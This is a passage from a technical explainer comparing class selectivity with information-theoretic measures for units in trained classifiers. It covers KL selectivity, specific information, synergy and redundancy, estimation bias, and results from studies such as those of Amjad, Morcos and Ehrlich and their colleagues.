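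A standard output layer could decode the class from this unit's output. If class c gets the score ct − c²/2, where t is the unit's output, the class whose level is nearest to t always scores highest. This takes one weight and one constant per class. However, at t = 1,000 the winning score is 500,000 and the runner-up's is 499,999.5, so a little noise would make the answer unreliable. The output could still carry much of the information despite the noise. If each output were equally compatible with ten neighbouring classes, the information gain would still be 6.64 bits, more than six times the maximum for an on/off unit.

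The level unit is unlikely to appear in a trained network, and it isn't evidence about what networks do. It shows that a unit with a low selectivity index can still have a large gain, while the unit that almost never fires shows that the gain can be close to zero even when the index is high.

### KL selectivity

Amjad and colleagues wanted a score that would still be high for a unit that responds to one class among many, but that would use the whole distribution of responses instead of two averages. They compare how the unit responds to one class with how it responds overall. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which is zero when they are identical. KL selectivity is the largest such divergence over all classes:

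$$S_{KL}(U) = \max_y \sum_u p(u|y)\,\log_2\frac{p(u|y)}{p(u)}$$

For a unit that fires for k of C classes, with k at most C/2, the largest divergence is log2(C/k), which is also the information when the unit fires. With ten classes, a unit that fires only for cats scores 3.32 bits. A unit that fires for everything except cats also scores 3.32 bits, because the formula counts silence as a response, although the unit's selectivity index would be near zero.

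The score also works better for the three awkward units. It equals the gain for two of them, at 1 bit for the unit with equal means and 9.97 bits for the unit with a level per class. For the unit that almost never fires, it is 0.085 bits, far below the 9.97 bits for a unit that fires on the whole class.

KL selectivity can never be smaller than the information gain. The reason is that the gain is an average of the same divergences, weighted by class frequency:

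$$I(U;Y) = \sum_y p(y)\sum_u p(u|y)\,\log_2\frac{p(u|y)}{p(u)}$$

The average divergence across classes cannot exceed the largest. Amjad and colleagues prove this, but incorrectly add that the two are equal only when both are zero. They are equal whenever every class has the same divergence. For example, both are 1 bit for a unit that fires for exactly half the classes.

The bound is loose in the cases that matter most for selectivity. The divergences are never negative, so the gain is at least the largest divergence times the frequency of its class. With 1,000 equally frequent classes, the gain is between a thousandth of the KL selectivity and all of it. The one-class unit is near the bottom of that range, with 9.97 bits of KL selectivity and 0.011 bits of gain. As the number of classes rises from ten to 1,000, the KL selectivity of a one-class unit triples and its gain falls by a factor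 of about 40.

Amjad and colleagues also describe a measure that asks a narrower question than information gain does. For each class, they compute how much the unit's response reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to that class or not, and they keep the highest value. They call it labelled mutual information. For the k-of-C units with 1,000 classes, the three measures compare as follows, in bits:

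| k | Information gain | KL selectivity | Labelled mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 6.64 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.469 | 3.32 | 0.0033 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.0010 |

Which unit carries more information depends on the task. If the task is to spot ladybirds, a unit that fires only for ladybirds carries eleven times as much information as one that fires for ladybirds and 499 other classes. If the task is to name the class of any image, the 500-class unit carries 88 times as much as the ladybird unit. The reversal comes from the change of task, not from how rarely the ladybird unit fires, because both comparisons are averages over all images. Classifying an image into one of 1,000 classes involves 1,000 yes-or-no questions like "ladybird or not", and a one-class unit is the best on/off unit for only one of them.

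### The two meanings of "specific information"

Amjad and colleagues call the divergence for a single class its "specific information". They take the term from *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010), a theoretical paper on how several variables share information about another. In neuroscience the term usually refers to a different quantity, and the two values can differ a lot.

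The other usage goes back to work by DeWeese and Meister in 1999. They were interested in single responses of a nerve cell, and asked how much the uncertainty about the stimulus changes when one particular response occurs. With classes in place of stimuli, this is

$$i(u) = H(Y) - H(Y|U{=}u)$$

For u = "fires", i(u) is the information when the unit fires. In 2003, Butts used i(u) to define a measure for single stimuli, the stimulus-specific information, which is the average of i(u) over the responses that a given stimulus produces. Butts and Goldman explain in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (2006) that the measure is based on the idea that a neuron encodes a stimulus well if the stimulus evokes responses that few other stimuli could have caused.

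The two meanings of specific information give very different values for the ladybird unit. Measured by divergence, the specific information for ladybirds is 8.4 bits, because "ladybird" becomes that much less surprising when its probability rises from 0.1% to 33%. The measure DeWeese and Meister proposed gives only the 2.4 bits worked out above for firing, because it depends on the uncertainty over all classes, not just the probability of ladybirds.

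The two measures agree for the noise-free k-of-C units, which makes them easy to confuse. They differ when units make mistakes or when some classes are more frequent than others, and with unequal classes they can have opposite signs. The following example adapts one from the slides of Butts's talk *Simple Measures of Visual Encoding vs. Information Theory* to images. Suppose three quarters of the images show dogs and the rest show cats, and a unit fires on all the cats and a third of the dogs. Before the response is known, the uncertainty about the class is 0.81 bits. When the unit fires, cats and dogs are equally likely, so the uncertainty rises to 1 bit and the information is −0.19 bits. When the unit is silent, the image must show a dog, so the information is 0.81 bits.

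By Butts's measure, which is −0.19 bits for cats and 0.48 for dogs, dogs are the better-encoded class. The divergence is 1 bit for cats and 0.08 for dogs, which reverses the ranking. Weighted by class frequency, both measures average to the same information gain, 0.31 bits. The unit fires on every cat, so calling it a cat detector describes its behaviour correctly, but an observer who sees it fire becomes less sure of the label.

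Information gain can never be negative, but the response-side measure can be. DeWeese and Meister proved that there is a trade-off between being additive and never going below zero. According to Williams and Beer, their proof shows that the response-side measure is the only additive one, meaning that the information from reading one unit and then another adds up to the information from reading both, and that the divergence is the only one that never goes below zero. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2007) compares four candidate measures for a single stimulus and finds that none has all the mathematical properties of information gain.

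One of Bezzi's four measures is H(U) − H(U|y), the reduction in uncertainty about the response once the stimulus is known. It is higher for stimuli that produce more predictable responses, which can give odd results. Bezzi applies all four measures to a model of a place cell, a cell in a rat's brain that fires when the rat is in a particular location. The rat runs along a track with six positions. The cell fires at about 20 spikes a second, with some variation, in one position and is silent in the others. The other three measures are highest for the position where the cell fires. H(U) − H(U|y) is lowest there, because the firing rate varies in that position and is always zero elsewhere.

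The names overlap badly enough to need a table. In each formula, u is a response of the unit and y is a class.

| Quantity | Belongs to | Name, and who uses it | Can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H(Y) - H(Y\mid u)$ | a response | "specific information" in Butts and Goldman; "response-specific information" in Williams and Beer | yes |
| $\sum_u p(u\mid y)\log_2\frac{p(u\mid y)}{p(u)}$ | a class | "specific information" in Williams and Beer and Amjad and colleagues; "stimulus specific surprise" in Bezzi | no |
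| $\sum_u p(u\mid y)\,[H(Y) - H(Y\mid u)]$ | a class | "stimulus-specific information" in Butts and Goldman | yes |
| $H(U) - H(U\mid y)$ | a class | "stimulus specific information" in Bezzi | yes |

All four formulas give the information gain when averaged over responses or over classes. Bezzi's list of four candidates has a fifth formula in place of the response-side one, the information about whether the stimulus is y or not. This formula does not average to the information gain. Its largest value over classes is the labelled mutual information of Amjad and colleagues.

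Butts and Goldman's results give a reason not to name a unit after the class that excites it most. They modelled a neuron whose average firing rate follows a bell-shaped curve as the angle of a stimulus changes, with its peak at 0°. When the neuron's responses were fairly reliable, the best-encoded angles were 37° to either side of the peak, close to where the curve is steepest and a small change of angle alters the firing rate most. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded angle moved to the peak, because only very high firing rates still stood out. They found the same shift in a model fitted to wind-sensitive neurons of the cricket, where the best-encoded directions were 67° from the peak at the measured noise level and moved to the peak when the noise tripled. The underlying point applies to any unit with graded responses, although image classes have no natural order like angles,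 so a steep part of the curve has no direct counterpart in a classifier. The selectivity index picks out the class with the highest mean activation, but a unit may carry more information about a class that it responds to only moderately, if few other classes produce that moderate response.

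## What several units reveal together

Each layer of a classifier receives the responses of all the units below it at once, so what matters to it is how much those units reveal jointly. Adding up their separate information gains usually gives the wrong figure. The right one comes from reading the units in order and counting only what each of them adds:

$$I(U_1,\dots,U_n;Y) = I(U_1;Y) + I(U_2;Y|U_1) + \dots + I(U_n;Y|U_1,\dots,U_{n-1})$$

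The second term is the information that unit 2 adds once the response of unit 1 is known. It is smaller than unit 2's own gain if unit 1 has already supplied some of the same information, and larger if unit 2's response is meaningful only when unit 1's response is known.

### Two codes for 1,000 classes

A layer can identify 1,000 equally frequent classes without error if it has 1,000 units that each fire for a single class. A layer with only ten units can do the same. If the classes are numbered from 0 to 999 and written as ten-digit binary numbers, each unit can represent one digit and fire when that digit is 1. Each of these ten units fires for between 488 and 500 classes.

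The ten units each have a gain of almost exactly 1 bit, and their gains add up to 10.00 bits for a label that contains 9.97. The one-class units have a gain of 0.0114 bits each, which adds up to 11.4 bits. This is more than the label contains, so the sum must count some information more than once. If the ladybird unit fires, the silence of the other 999 units adds no information, but each unit's separate gain includes the information its silence gives when the other units are unknown. When someone reads the units in order, the first adds 0.0114 bits and the 500th adds 0.0104. The last adds nothing, because the other 999 already determine the class.

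The one-class code uses a hundred times as many units as the ten-unit code to carry the same information. A hundred one-class units together carry 1.13 bits, barely more than a single unit of the ten-unit code.

In exchange, the selective code makes any grouping of the classes easy to read out. To detect all the insects, a unit in the next layer needs a weight of 1 from each insect unit, a weight of 0 from the others, and a threshold of 0.5. This works for all 2^1000 ways of dividing the classes into two groups. With the ten-unit code, a weighted sum and a threshold can't separate the classes whose last two binary digits are equal from the rest. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that they can produce fewer than 2^79 of the groupings from this code.

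A classifier only has to identify single classes, though, not every grouping of them, and the ten-unit code allows that. An output layer can score each class by counting the units whose responses differ from that class's pattern and negating the count, which takes weights of 1 and −1 and one constant per class. The right class then scores 0 and every other class scores −1 or less.

The selective code is also less vulnerable to the failure of a single unit. If a one-class unit goes permanently silent, the network fails on at most one class in a thousand. In the binary code, losing the unit for the last digit makes every odd-numbered class produce the same pattern as the even-numbered class before it, so half the answers are wrong.

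### Identical units, exclusive-or and shared noise

**Identical units.** Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has two identical units that fire for the five four-legged animals. Each has a gain of 1 bit, but together they also provide 1 bit. Label information that several units each carry is called redundant. Amjad and colleagues point out that a ranking by information gain puts both units at the top, although the network needs only one of them. If the next layer gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.5, it can drop the second and give the first a weight of 0.8.

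Units can overlap in this way without being identical. A unit that fires for the four vehicle classes has a gain of 0.97 bits, but it adds only 0.36 bits once the response of the four-legged unit is known, because it then only separates vehicles from birds.

**Exclusive-or.** Now suppose there are two equally frequent classes, cats and dogs, and two on/off units that respond like this:

| Class | Share of that class's images | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
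|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | half | fires | silent |
| Cat | half | silent | fires |
| Dog | half | fires | fires |
| Dog | half | silent | silent |

Each unit fires on half the cats and half the dogs, so its information gain and selectivity index are both 0. But the picture shows a cat when exactly one unit fires and a dog otherwise, so the two responses together provide the full 1 bit. Label information that is available only from the joint response is called synergy, and it can't be found by ranking single units. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compares such a pair to an encrypted text and its key.

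**Shared noise.** The units in the third pair have graded responses. Suppose pictures of cats and dogs come in four equally common brightness levels, 0 to 3, independent of class. Unit A outputs the brightness for a dog and the brightness plus 1 for a cat. Unit B outputs the brightness for both. Unit A alone identifies the class in a quarter of cases, because only dogs produce a 0 and only cats produce a 4, so its gain is 0.25 bits. Unit B alone has a gain of 0. But A minus B is 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog, so the pair provides 1 bit.

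The brightness unit from the first section, which varied a great deal but carried no information about the class on its own, could therefore be very useful. The next layer needs only one positive and one negative weight to use this pair, which would not be enough for the exclusive-or pair.

Shared noise can also make units less useful. If unit B also output the brightness plus 1 for cats, it would duplicate unit A, and the pair would have a gain of only 0.25 bits. If unit B added 1 for dogs instead, the difference between the two units would again identify the class. In neuroscience, *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) reviews two decades of work on this question and explains that the accuracy of a population of neurons depends on whether and how they share their variability.

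### Mixed selectivity and untuned neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for both effects in recordings. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in memory and planning. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. Depending on the type of task, they then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in order. Two types of task and twelve possible sequences gave 24 conditions.

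Many of the neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of the task and the objects rather than to any one of them. When Rigotti and colleagues altered the data so that no single neuron's average response distinguished, for example, one type of task from the other, they could still decode the type of task from the population.

Mixed responses also help with the kind of grouping that the ten-unit code couldn't handle. Suppose a next-layer unit has to fire when exactly one of two specialised on/off units, u1 and u2, does. No weighted sum of u1 and u2 with a threshold can do this. If a third unit, u3, fires exactly when both do, the sum u1 + u2 − 2u3 always gives the right answer. More generally, the more independently the responses vary across conditions, the more groupings a weighted sum can pick out. Rigotti and colleagues measured this as the dimensionality of the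 neural activity, and found that it collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This is consistent with the monkeys relying on it, although a lapse of attention could have caused both the collapse and the mistakes.

One-class units make every grouping of classes available, but the case for them is weaker because other units can do this too. A thousand units that each fire for a random half of 1,000 classes would almost certainly allow every grouping, though some groupings would need large weights, which amplify noise. Each of these units would carry about 1 bit, compared with 0.0114 bits for a one-class unit.

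It is still unclear how common mixed selectivity is in the brain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* compared part of the prefrontal cortex with the posterior parietal cortex. It found limited selectivity of the useful, non-additive kind in both areas, with somewhat more in the prefrontal area.

Zylberberg (2017), in *Untuned but not irrelevant*, combined theoretical calculations with recordings from mouse visual cortex to study neurons whose average firing rate doesn't depend on the stimulus, the brain's counterpart of unit B. These untuned neurons added information when their variability was correlated with that of tuned neurons, and this did not depend on weak tuning that the experimenters had missed. He also found conditions under which replacing some tuned neurons with untuned ones makes the whole population more informative, so selecting only tuned neurons would then lose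 information.

Such neurons are common. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. On average, 34% had no appreciable tuning, and the analysis kept them because they could contribute through shared noise. More recently, *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* reported that neurons with little selectivity for the overall direction of motion contributed to a precise population code. It also found that using only half of the untuned neurons barely reduced the precision, which could mean that these neurons are highly redundant or that they matter little.

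A trained classifier usually has no random noise when in use, but pictures of the same class differ in brightness, pose and background. These differences affect many units at once, so one unit's response can still help to correct another's.

### Partial information decomposition

For two units, the information about the label can be of four kinds: information that only unit 1 carries, information that only unit 2 carries, redundancy and synergy. Call them Q1, Q2, R and S. Then

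$$I(U_1;Y) = R + Q_1$$

$$I(U_2;Y) = R + Q_2$$

$$I(U_1,U_2;Y) = R + Q_1 + Q_2 + S$$

There are three equations and four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives S − R, so the ordinary measures show only whether synergy or redundancy is larger. This is because, as *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023) explains, classical information theory does not define what it means for two pieces of information to be the same. Two units with gains of 1 bit each might carry the same information or different information.

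Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, adds a definition of redundancy, and the other three quantities follow from it. The definition has to meet certain conditions. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) lists two of them: the redundancy of a unit with itself is its own information gain, and adding another unit to a group can't increase the group's redundancy. If we also require that none of the four parts is negative, these conditions settle all three of the pairs above, in bits:

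| Pair | Gain of each unit | Gain together | Redundancy | Unique to one unit | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared noise | 0.25 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The conditions don't determine redundancy and synergy in every case. Suppose there are four equally frequent classes and two units that each give one binary digit of the class number. Each unit has a gain of 1 bit and together they have 2, so redundancy and synergy are equal. It seems natural that both are zero, and a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues derived from decision theory in 2014 gives that answer. The definition that Ehrlich and colleagues use gives 0.415 bits of each, because knowing that at least one of the two digits is right rules out one of the four classes. Researchers have proposed many definitions and haven't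 agreed on one, so a published figure for synergy depends partly on the definition used.

With more than two units, there can also be mixtures, such as information available either from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 jointly. If unit 3 fired for every cat, the exclusive-or pair would still have 1 bit of synergy, but removing either member of the pair would lose no information. There are 7,579 separate parts for five units and over 7.8 million for six, so a full decomposition of a real layer is impossible in practice.

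### Decomposing trained classifiers

Ehrlich and colleagues summarise the decomposition in one number, which they call representational complexity. For each part of the information they take the smallest number of units that can supply it, and then they average over the parts:

$$\text{complexity} = \frac{1}{I(U_1,\dots,U_n;Y)}\sum_{\alpha} m_\alpha\,\Pi_\alpha$$

Here Π_α is the size of a part in bits and m_α is the number of units needed to obtain it. A complexity of 1 means that all the information can be obtained from single units. One-class units always have a complexity of 1, while a binary code for 16 classes in four units has a complexity of 1.67.

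The networks were small enough to analyse in full. The one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had seven layers, three of which had five units each, and each unit could take eight values. Over 20 training runs, it reached an average accuracy of 99.9% on the training images and 95.1% on the test images. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers than in earlier ones. It also ended up close to 1 in the last small layers of a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, though that network's accuracy was 99.9% on the training images and only 68.9% on the test images.

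Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether the hidden layers were simply copying the output layer, which has one unit per class, by training a version whose output was a binary code with a complexity of 1.46. The complexity of the hidden layers still fell below 1.46.

The result means that by the end of training most of the label information in these layers was available from one unit at a time. It doesn't mean that the units were class-selective, since five copies of the same half-class unit would also have a complexity of 1. It is unclear how far the result holds for ordinary networks. Picking five units at random from a larger layer can give an estimate of complexity that is too high or too low, because the other units may duplicate what the five carry or combine with them. Sorting all the units into five groups gives proper bounds, but the upper bound is the lower one multiplied by the group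 size, so for a layer of 500 units they differ by a factor of 100.

The results also depend on the measure used. When Ehrlich and colleagues applied an alternative measure by Reing and colleagues to the same MNIST network, its value fell only early in training, stayed higher throughout and did not decrease steadily from layer to layer.

*Shannon observables* (2025) reports that as an MNIST classifier trained, its information about the digit generally became more redundant and depended less on particular neurons. Some of the redundancy comes from the pictures themselves. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) split CIFAR-10 images into components, such as bands of coarse and fine detail, and found a lot of redundant and synergistic information about the class but little that was unique to one component. The features a trained network had learned were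 still redundant.

The training method also affects redundancy. Dropout switches off random units during training, which discourages a network from relying on any one of them. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) found that dropout increased redundancy but made the network use its units less efficiently. Amjad and colleagues found that single units carried more information with dropout than with a penalty on large weights, which they also attribute to redundancy.

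### Why a layer can lose information while its units gain it

Each layer computes its activations from the layer below and nothing else. If two pictures produce the same activations in one layer, they produce the same activations in every later layer, so a network can merge pictures but can never separate them again. For this reason a later layer can't contain more information about the label than an earlier one:

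$$I(\text{later layer};Y) \le I(\text{earlier layer};Y)$$

This is the data processing inequality. It applies to whole layers and puts no such limit on single units. Suppose there are four equally frequent classes: cat, dog, car and truck. An early layer has two exclusive-or pairs, one that separates animals from vehicles and one that separates cats and cars from dogs and trucks. Each of its four units has a gain of 0, but the layer carries the full 2 bits. Two layers later, a layer has four units that all fire for animals. Each has a gain of 1 bit, but together they also carry only 1 bit, so the average gain per unit has risen by 1 bit while the layer's total information has fallen by 1 bit.

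Amjad and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why single units in their networks generally became more informative with depth, and conclude that the deeper layers were more redundant. Their ablations support this. In the 500-unit fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network could no longer classify anything, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

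In an ordinary network, however, the loss of information from layer to layer is hard to measure. Activations are recorded so precisely that two different pictures almost never produce exactly the same ones. As Ehrlich and colleagues explain, every layer then contains all the information about the labels of a finite set of pictures, so the total doesn't fall.

Researchers have often sorted the activations into a few bins to get around this, but the binned values don't have to obey the inequality. With a threshold at zero, the equal-means unit from the previous section has a gain of 0 bits, but the two ReLU units that decode it have a joint gain of 1 bit. The measured information rises even though all the information in the second layer comes from the first. Ehrlich and colleagues avoided the problem by also restricting the units to a few values during training, so that each later layer received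 only the values they measured.

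## Selectivity and information measured in the same trained classifiers

Most of the information figures so far are for invented units, whose response to every class is set by definition. For a real unit, researchers have to estimate the same quantities from a limited set of labelled images. These estimates can be wrong, and the errors affect selective and unselective units unequally.

### From activations to bits

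The usual method is to put the unit's activations into bins and count. If, out of N labelled images, n(u,c) have class c and land in bin u, and n(u) and n(c) are the totals for that bin and that class, the estimated gain is

$$\hat I(U;Y) = \sum_{u,c} \frac{n(u,c)}{N}\,\log_2\frac{N\,n(u,c)}{n(u)\,n(c)}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes, and a unit's activation is sorted into two bins, "fires" and "silent". If the unit fires on 800 of the cat images and on 100 images of each other class, the mutual information between its binned activation and the class label is 0.16 bits.

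The number of bins is difficult to choose. Unless a unit is often silent, two images almost never give it exactly the same activation, so if the bins are fine enough, each contains at most one image. The activation then appears to identify the class every time, even for the unit that only tracks brightness.

The error grows steadily with the number of bins. The table shows the average result for a unit with random activations, for which the correct answer is always 0. It assumes 50,000 images spread evenly over 1,000 classes, with the same number of images in each bin.

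| Number of bins | Information counted, in bits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0146 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 50,000 (one image per bin) | 9.97 |

More images would reduce these errors but wouldn't fix another drawback of fine bins, which is that information gain ignores how far apart two activations are. If a unit's output for cats differed from its output for dogs only in the sixth decimal place, it would carry the full 1 bit about cats versus dogs, although the next layer could hardly use the difference. Amjad and colleagues give this as one reason for using only two bins. With two bins, the measured information always corresponds to a distinction that a single threshold can make.

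Their other reason is to keep the counting error small, so they want far fewer combinations of class and bin than images. With ten classes, two bins give 20 combinations, for 10,000 or 12,000 images. The estimate for a unit with no information would then be about 0.0006 bits, which is negligible when a unit can carry up to 1 bit.

### When a random unit beats a perfect detector

Estimates from raw counts can misrank units even on ImageNet's validation set, which also seems to meet that condition, with 50,000 images for 2,000 combinations of class and bin. A unit that fires at random on half of those images gets an estimate of 0.0146 bits, while a unit that fires on every ladybird and nothing else carries only 0.0114, so the random unit would rank higher.

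This happens because entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average. For n images that can fall into m bins, the shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. The gain is H(U) − H(U|Y). The estimate of H(U) uses all 50,000 images and is almost exactly right. The estimate of H(U|Y) averages over classes with only 50 images each, and chance makes each class look a little more consistent than it is. For example, the random unit might fire on 29 of the 50 ladybirds and 22 of the 50 maypoles, and this chance difference adds to the estimated information about the label.

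Subtracting the two shortfalls gives the expected error in the gain:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\sum_c (R_c - 1) - (R - 1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

R is the number of bins that the unit's responses can fall into, and R_c is the number they can fall into for images of class c. Stefano Panzeri and Alessandro Treves developed this kind of correction in the 1990s for recordings from nerve cells. For the random unit, both bins are possible in every class, so the bias is 999/(2 × 50,000 × 0.693), or 0.0144 bits, and subtracting it leaves almost nothing. For the perfect ladybird unit, only one bin is possible in each class, so the bias is almost zero and the estimate stays at 0.0114 bits, which correctly ranks it above the random unit.

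The correction works less well for units that rarely fire, because the count doesn't show which bins are possible. A unit that fires on 50 images chosen at random has an estimated information of about 0.0044 bits, and those images fall in only about 49 classes. Setting R_c to 2 for those classes and 1 for the rest removes only 0.0007 bits, while setting it to 2 for every class removes 0.0144 bits and makes the estimate negative.

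A simple alternative is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the count, so that any information measured is spurious. Shuffling gives the right baseline of 0.0044 bits for the unit that fires on 50 random images. The ladybird unit also fires on 50 images, so it has the same baseline, but subtracting it would leave 0.0070 bits instead of the true 0.0114. Shuffling is therefore better for testing whether a unit carries any information than for measuring how much. The ladybird unit passes this test easily, since the shuffled figure hardly varies between shuffles.

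### Batch normalization lowered selectivity and raised information

Morcos and colleagues measured both class selectivity and information about class labels in the same networks. They trained four 11-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization and four without it. Batch normalization rescales each feature map's values during training. It subtracts their average over a small batch of images, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

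Without the design change, a large fraction of the feature maps had a high selectivity index. Networks trained with it had substantially lower selectivity, but their feature maps had more mutual information with the label. This is the most direct evidence that selectivity and information can change in opposite directions in trained classifiers. The networks had the same layers and training data, and selectivity was not a reliable proxy for information when comparing them.

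The formula for a unit that fires for k of C classes gives one way this could happen. With ten classes, going from k = 1 to k = 3 lowers the selectivity index from 1 to 0.64 and raises the gain from 0.47 bits to 0.88. Batch normalization plausibly pushes units to fire for more classes. It usually comes just before the ReLU and centres each feature map's values on zero unless training shifts them. Roughly half the values are then positive, so few maps are silent on most images.

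The result has several limits:

- The comparison is between networks with and without batch normalization. It doesn't show that the less selective units inside one network carry more information than their selective neighbours.
- The networks without batch normalization also had many dead feature maps. These carry no information, so part of the increase could come from having fewer of them. They can't explain the fall in selectivity, because a dead map scores 0 on the index and pulls the average down.
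- Morcos and colleagues do not describe their bins. The counting error would be small, about 0.012 bits with 20 bins and 10,000 images. But batch normalization changes how activations are spread out, and equally spaced bins can capture more of the same information when the activations fill them more evenly.

Amjad and colleagues obtained a different result with fully connected networks. Combining batch normalization with dropout raised both the mutual information and the KL selectivity of single neurons. On CIFAR-10, more neurons were active in the deeper layers, and the neurons there scored higher on both measures.

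The two findings are compatible, partly because the measures differ. KL selectivity can never be lower than the information gain, so a large enough increase in information must raise it. Inactive neurons are probably the more important reason. A neuron that goes from never firing to firing for three of ten classes gains 0.88 bits of information, and its KL selectivity rises from 0 to 1.74. If it had previously fired for one class, its KL selectivity would have fallen from 3.32 to 1.74 while its information rose. Whether selectivity rises or falls can therefore depend on how many neurons were initially inactive.

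### Both quantities usually rise with depth

In Morcos and colleagues' networks, the selectivity index increased from early to late layers, both in the CIFAR-10 network and in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet.

Amjad and colleagues measured information and selectivity layer by layer. Their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), and four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons for CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with ReLU or sigmoid activation functions and with several ways of preventing overfitting. For each setting, they pooled results from 50 networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. For the sigmoid, the boundary between the two bins was at 0.5 instead of 0.

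On MNIST, entropy, mutual information and KL selectivity were all higher in the second hidden layer than in the first, in every setting. On FashionMNIST, the same was true of entropy and mutual information. KL selectivity also appeared to rise, but two bins were too coarse to show it. In a sigmoid network, for example, the rise became visible with four or eight. Finer bins can therefore change a comparison between layers, even though they hardly change the ranking of neurons within a layer.

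Results on CIFAR-10 were less clear, with only a small increase from the second hidden layer to the fourth. Amjad and colleagues think many neurons in these layers were inactive or uninformative. In one network's third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Inactive neurons score 0 on all three measures, so they can hide an increase among the others. In the first hidden layer, by contrast, the neurons' outputs varied a great deal, but this variation had little to do with the class.

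Information and selectivity rise together here because units in early layers are far from both the unit that fires for one class and the unit that fires for half of them, which carries more information. In a ten-class problem, a unit that fires on half the images of every class has an index and a gain of 0. If it changes to fire on 70% of the images from five classes and 30% of the others, its index rises to 0.19 and its gain to 0.12 bits. If it fires on all the images from those five classes and no others, its index reaches 0.38 and its gain 1 bit. The gain falls while the index continues to rise only when the unit then stops firing for some of those five classes.

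Because selectivity and information both increase with depth, pooling units from every layer would tend to produce a positive correlation between them, even if they were unrelated within each layer. Neither paper reports the correlation unit by unit.

A larger classifier shows the same rise in information. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) compared the visual cortex of rats with VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier. They sampled 250 units from each layer and estimated how much information each unit's activation carried about various properties of the image. In the convolutional layers, each unit was a single position in a feature map, so it responded to only a patch of the image.

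The information that single units carried about the class stayed low for about half the depth of the network, rose through the last convolutional layers and then jumped in the fully connected ones. An untrained copy of the network showed no such trend. Among simpler image properties, information about brightness fell from the first layer on. Information about contrast peaked in the third layer and information about edge direction in the fifth, and both then declined.

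The amounts of information are much less reliable than the trend. Muratore and colleagues used 20 bins and 1,500 images, which is fewer than two images per class and more than 13 combinations of class and bin per image. If the bins filled equally, the estimate for a unit with no information about the class would exceed 3 bits before any correction. They applied Panzeri and Treves's correction, but it works best with many images per class. The error also depends on how evenly a unit's activations fill the bins, which can differ between layers.

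Their other test avoids this problem. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of 100 units in one layer to distinguish ten ImageNet classes, then tested them on new images. Accuracy rose with single-unit information in the second half of the convolutional layers and was close to perfect in the final layers.

### Selective neurons in a model of tables

A single family of scores built from mutual information can also replace the selectivity index and information gain. In January 2026, Ricardo Knauer and Erik Rodner used such scores in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* to study TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts one column of a table from the others. They used hospital emergency department records to have the model predict outcomes such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. They then used the standard diagnosis codes in those records to look for neurons that responded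 to particular diagnoses.

They examined 192 neurons in each of 12 layers, or 2,304 in all. For each neuron i and diagnosis j, they estimated the mutual information and worked out what share p of all the neurons had at least as much information about that diagnosis. The two scores are

$$\text{surprisal}_{ij} = -\ln p_{ij}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{\text{surprisal}_{ij}}{\sum_c \text{surprisal}_{ic}}$$

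The most informative neuron for a diagnosis has p = 1/2304, which gives the highest possible surprisal, 7.74. The selectivity score measures how concentrated a neuron's high rankings are on one diagnosis. A neuron that ranked first for two diagnoses could score at most 0.5 for either.

Surprisal depends only on rank, so it doesn't measure how many bits of information a neuron carries about a diagnosis. Even if every neuron carried almost none, one of them would still have a surprisal of 7.74.

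Knauer and Rodner's significance test assumes, as its null hypothesis, that no neuron is specially connected to any diagnosis. Under this assumption, with C diagnoses, a given pair of neuron and diagnosis has probability (1 − s)^(C−1) of reaching a selectivity of s or more, and probability p of reaching its surprisal. They multiply the smaller probability by 2, because there are two scores, and by the number of pairs, to correct for testing many pairs.

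With this correction, surprisal cannot be significant on its own, because the smallest possible p is 1/N, where N is the number of neurons, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is more than 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that the result effectively depends on selectivity.

For each task, they picked the pair that best balanced the two scores. The surprisal values determine the ranks in this table.

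| Task | Diagnosis | Neuron's rank for that diagnosis | Surprisal | Selectivity | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
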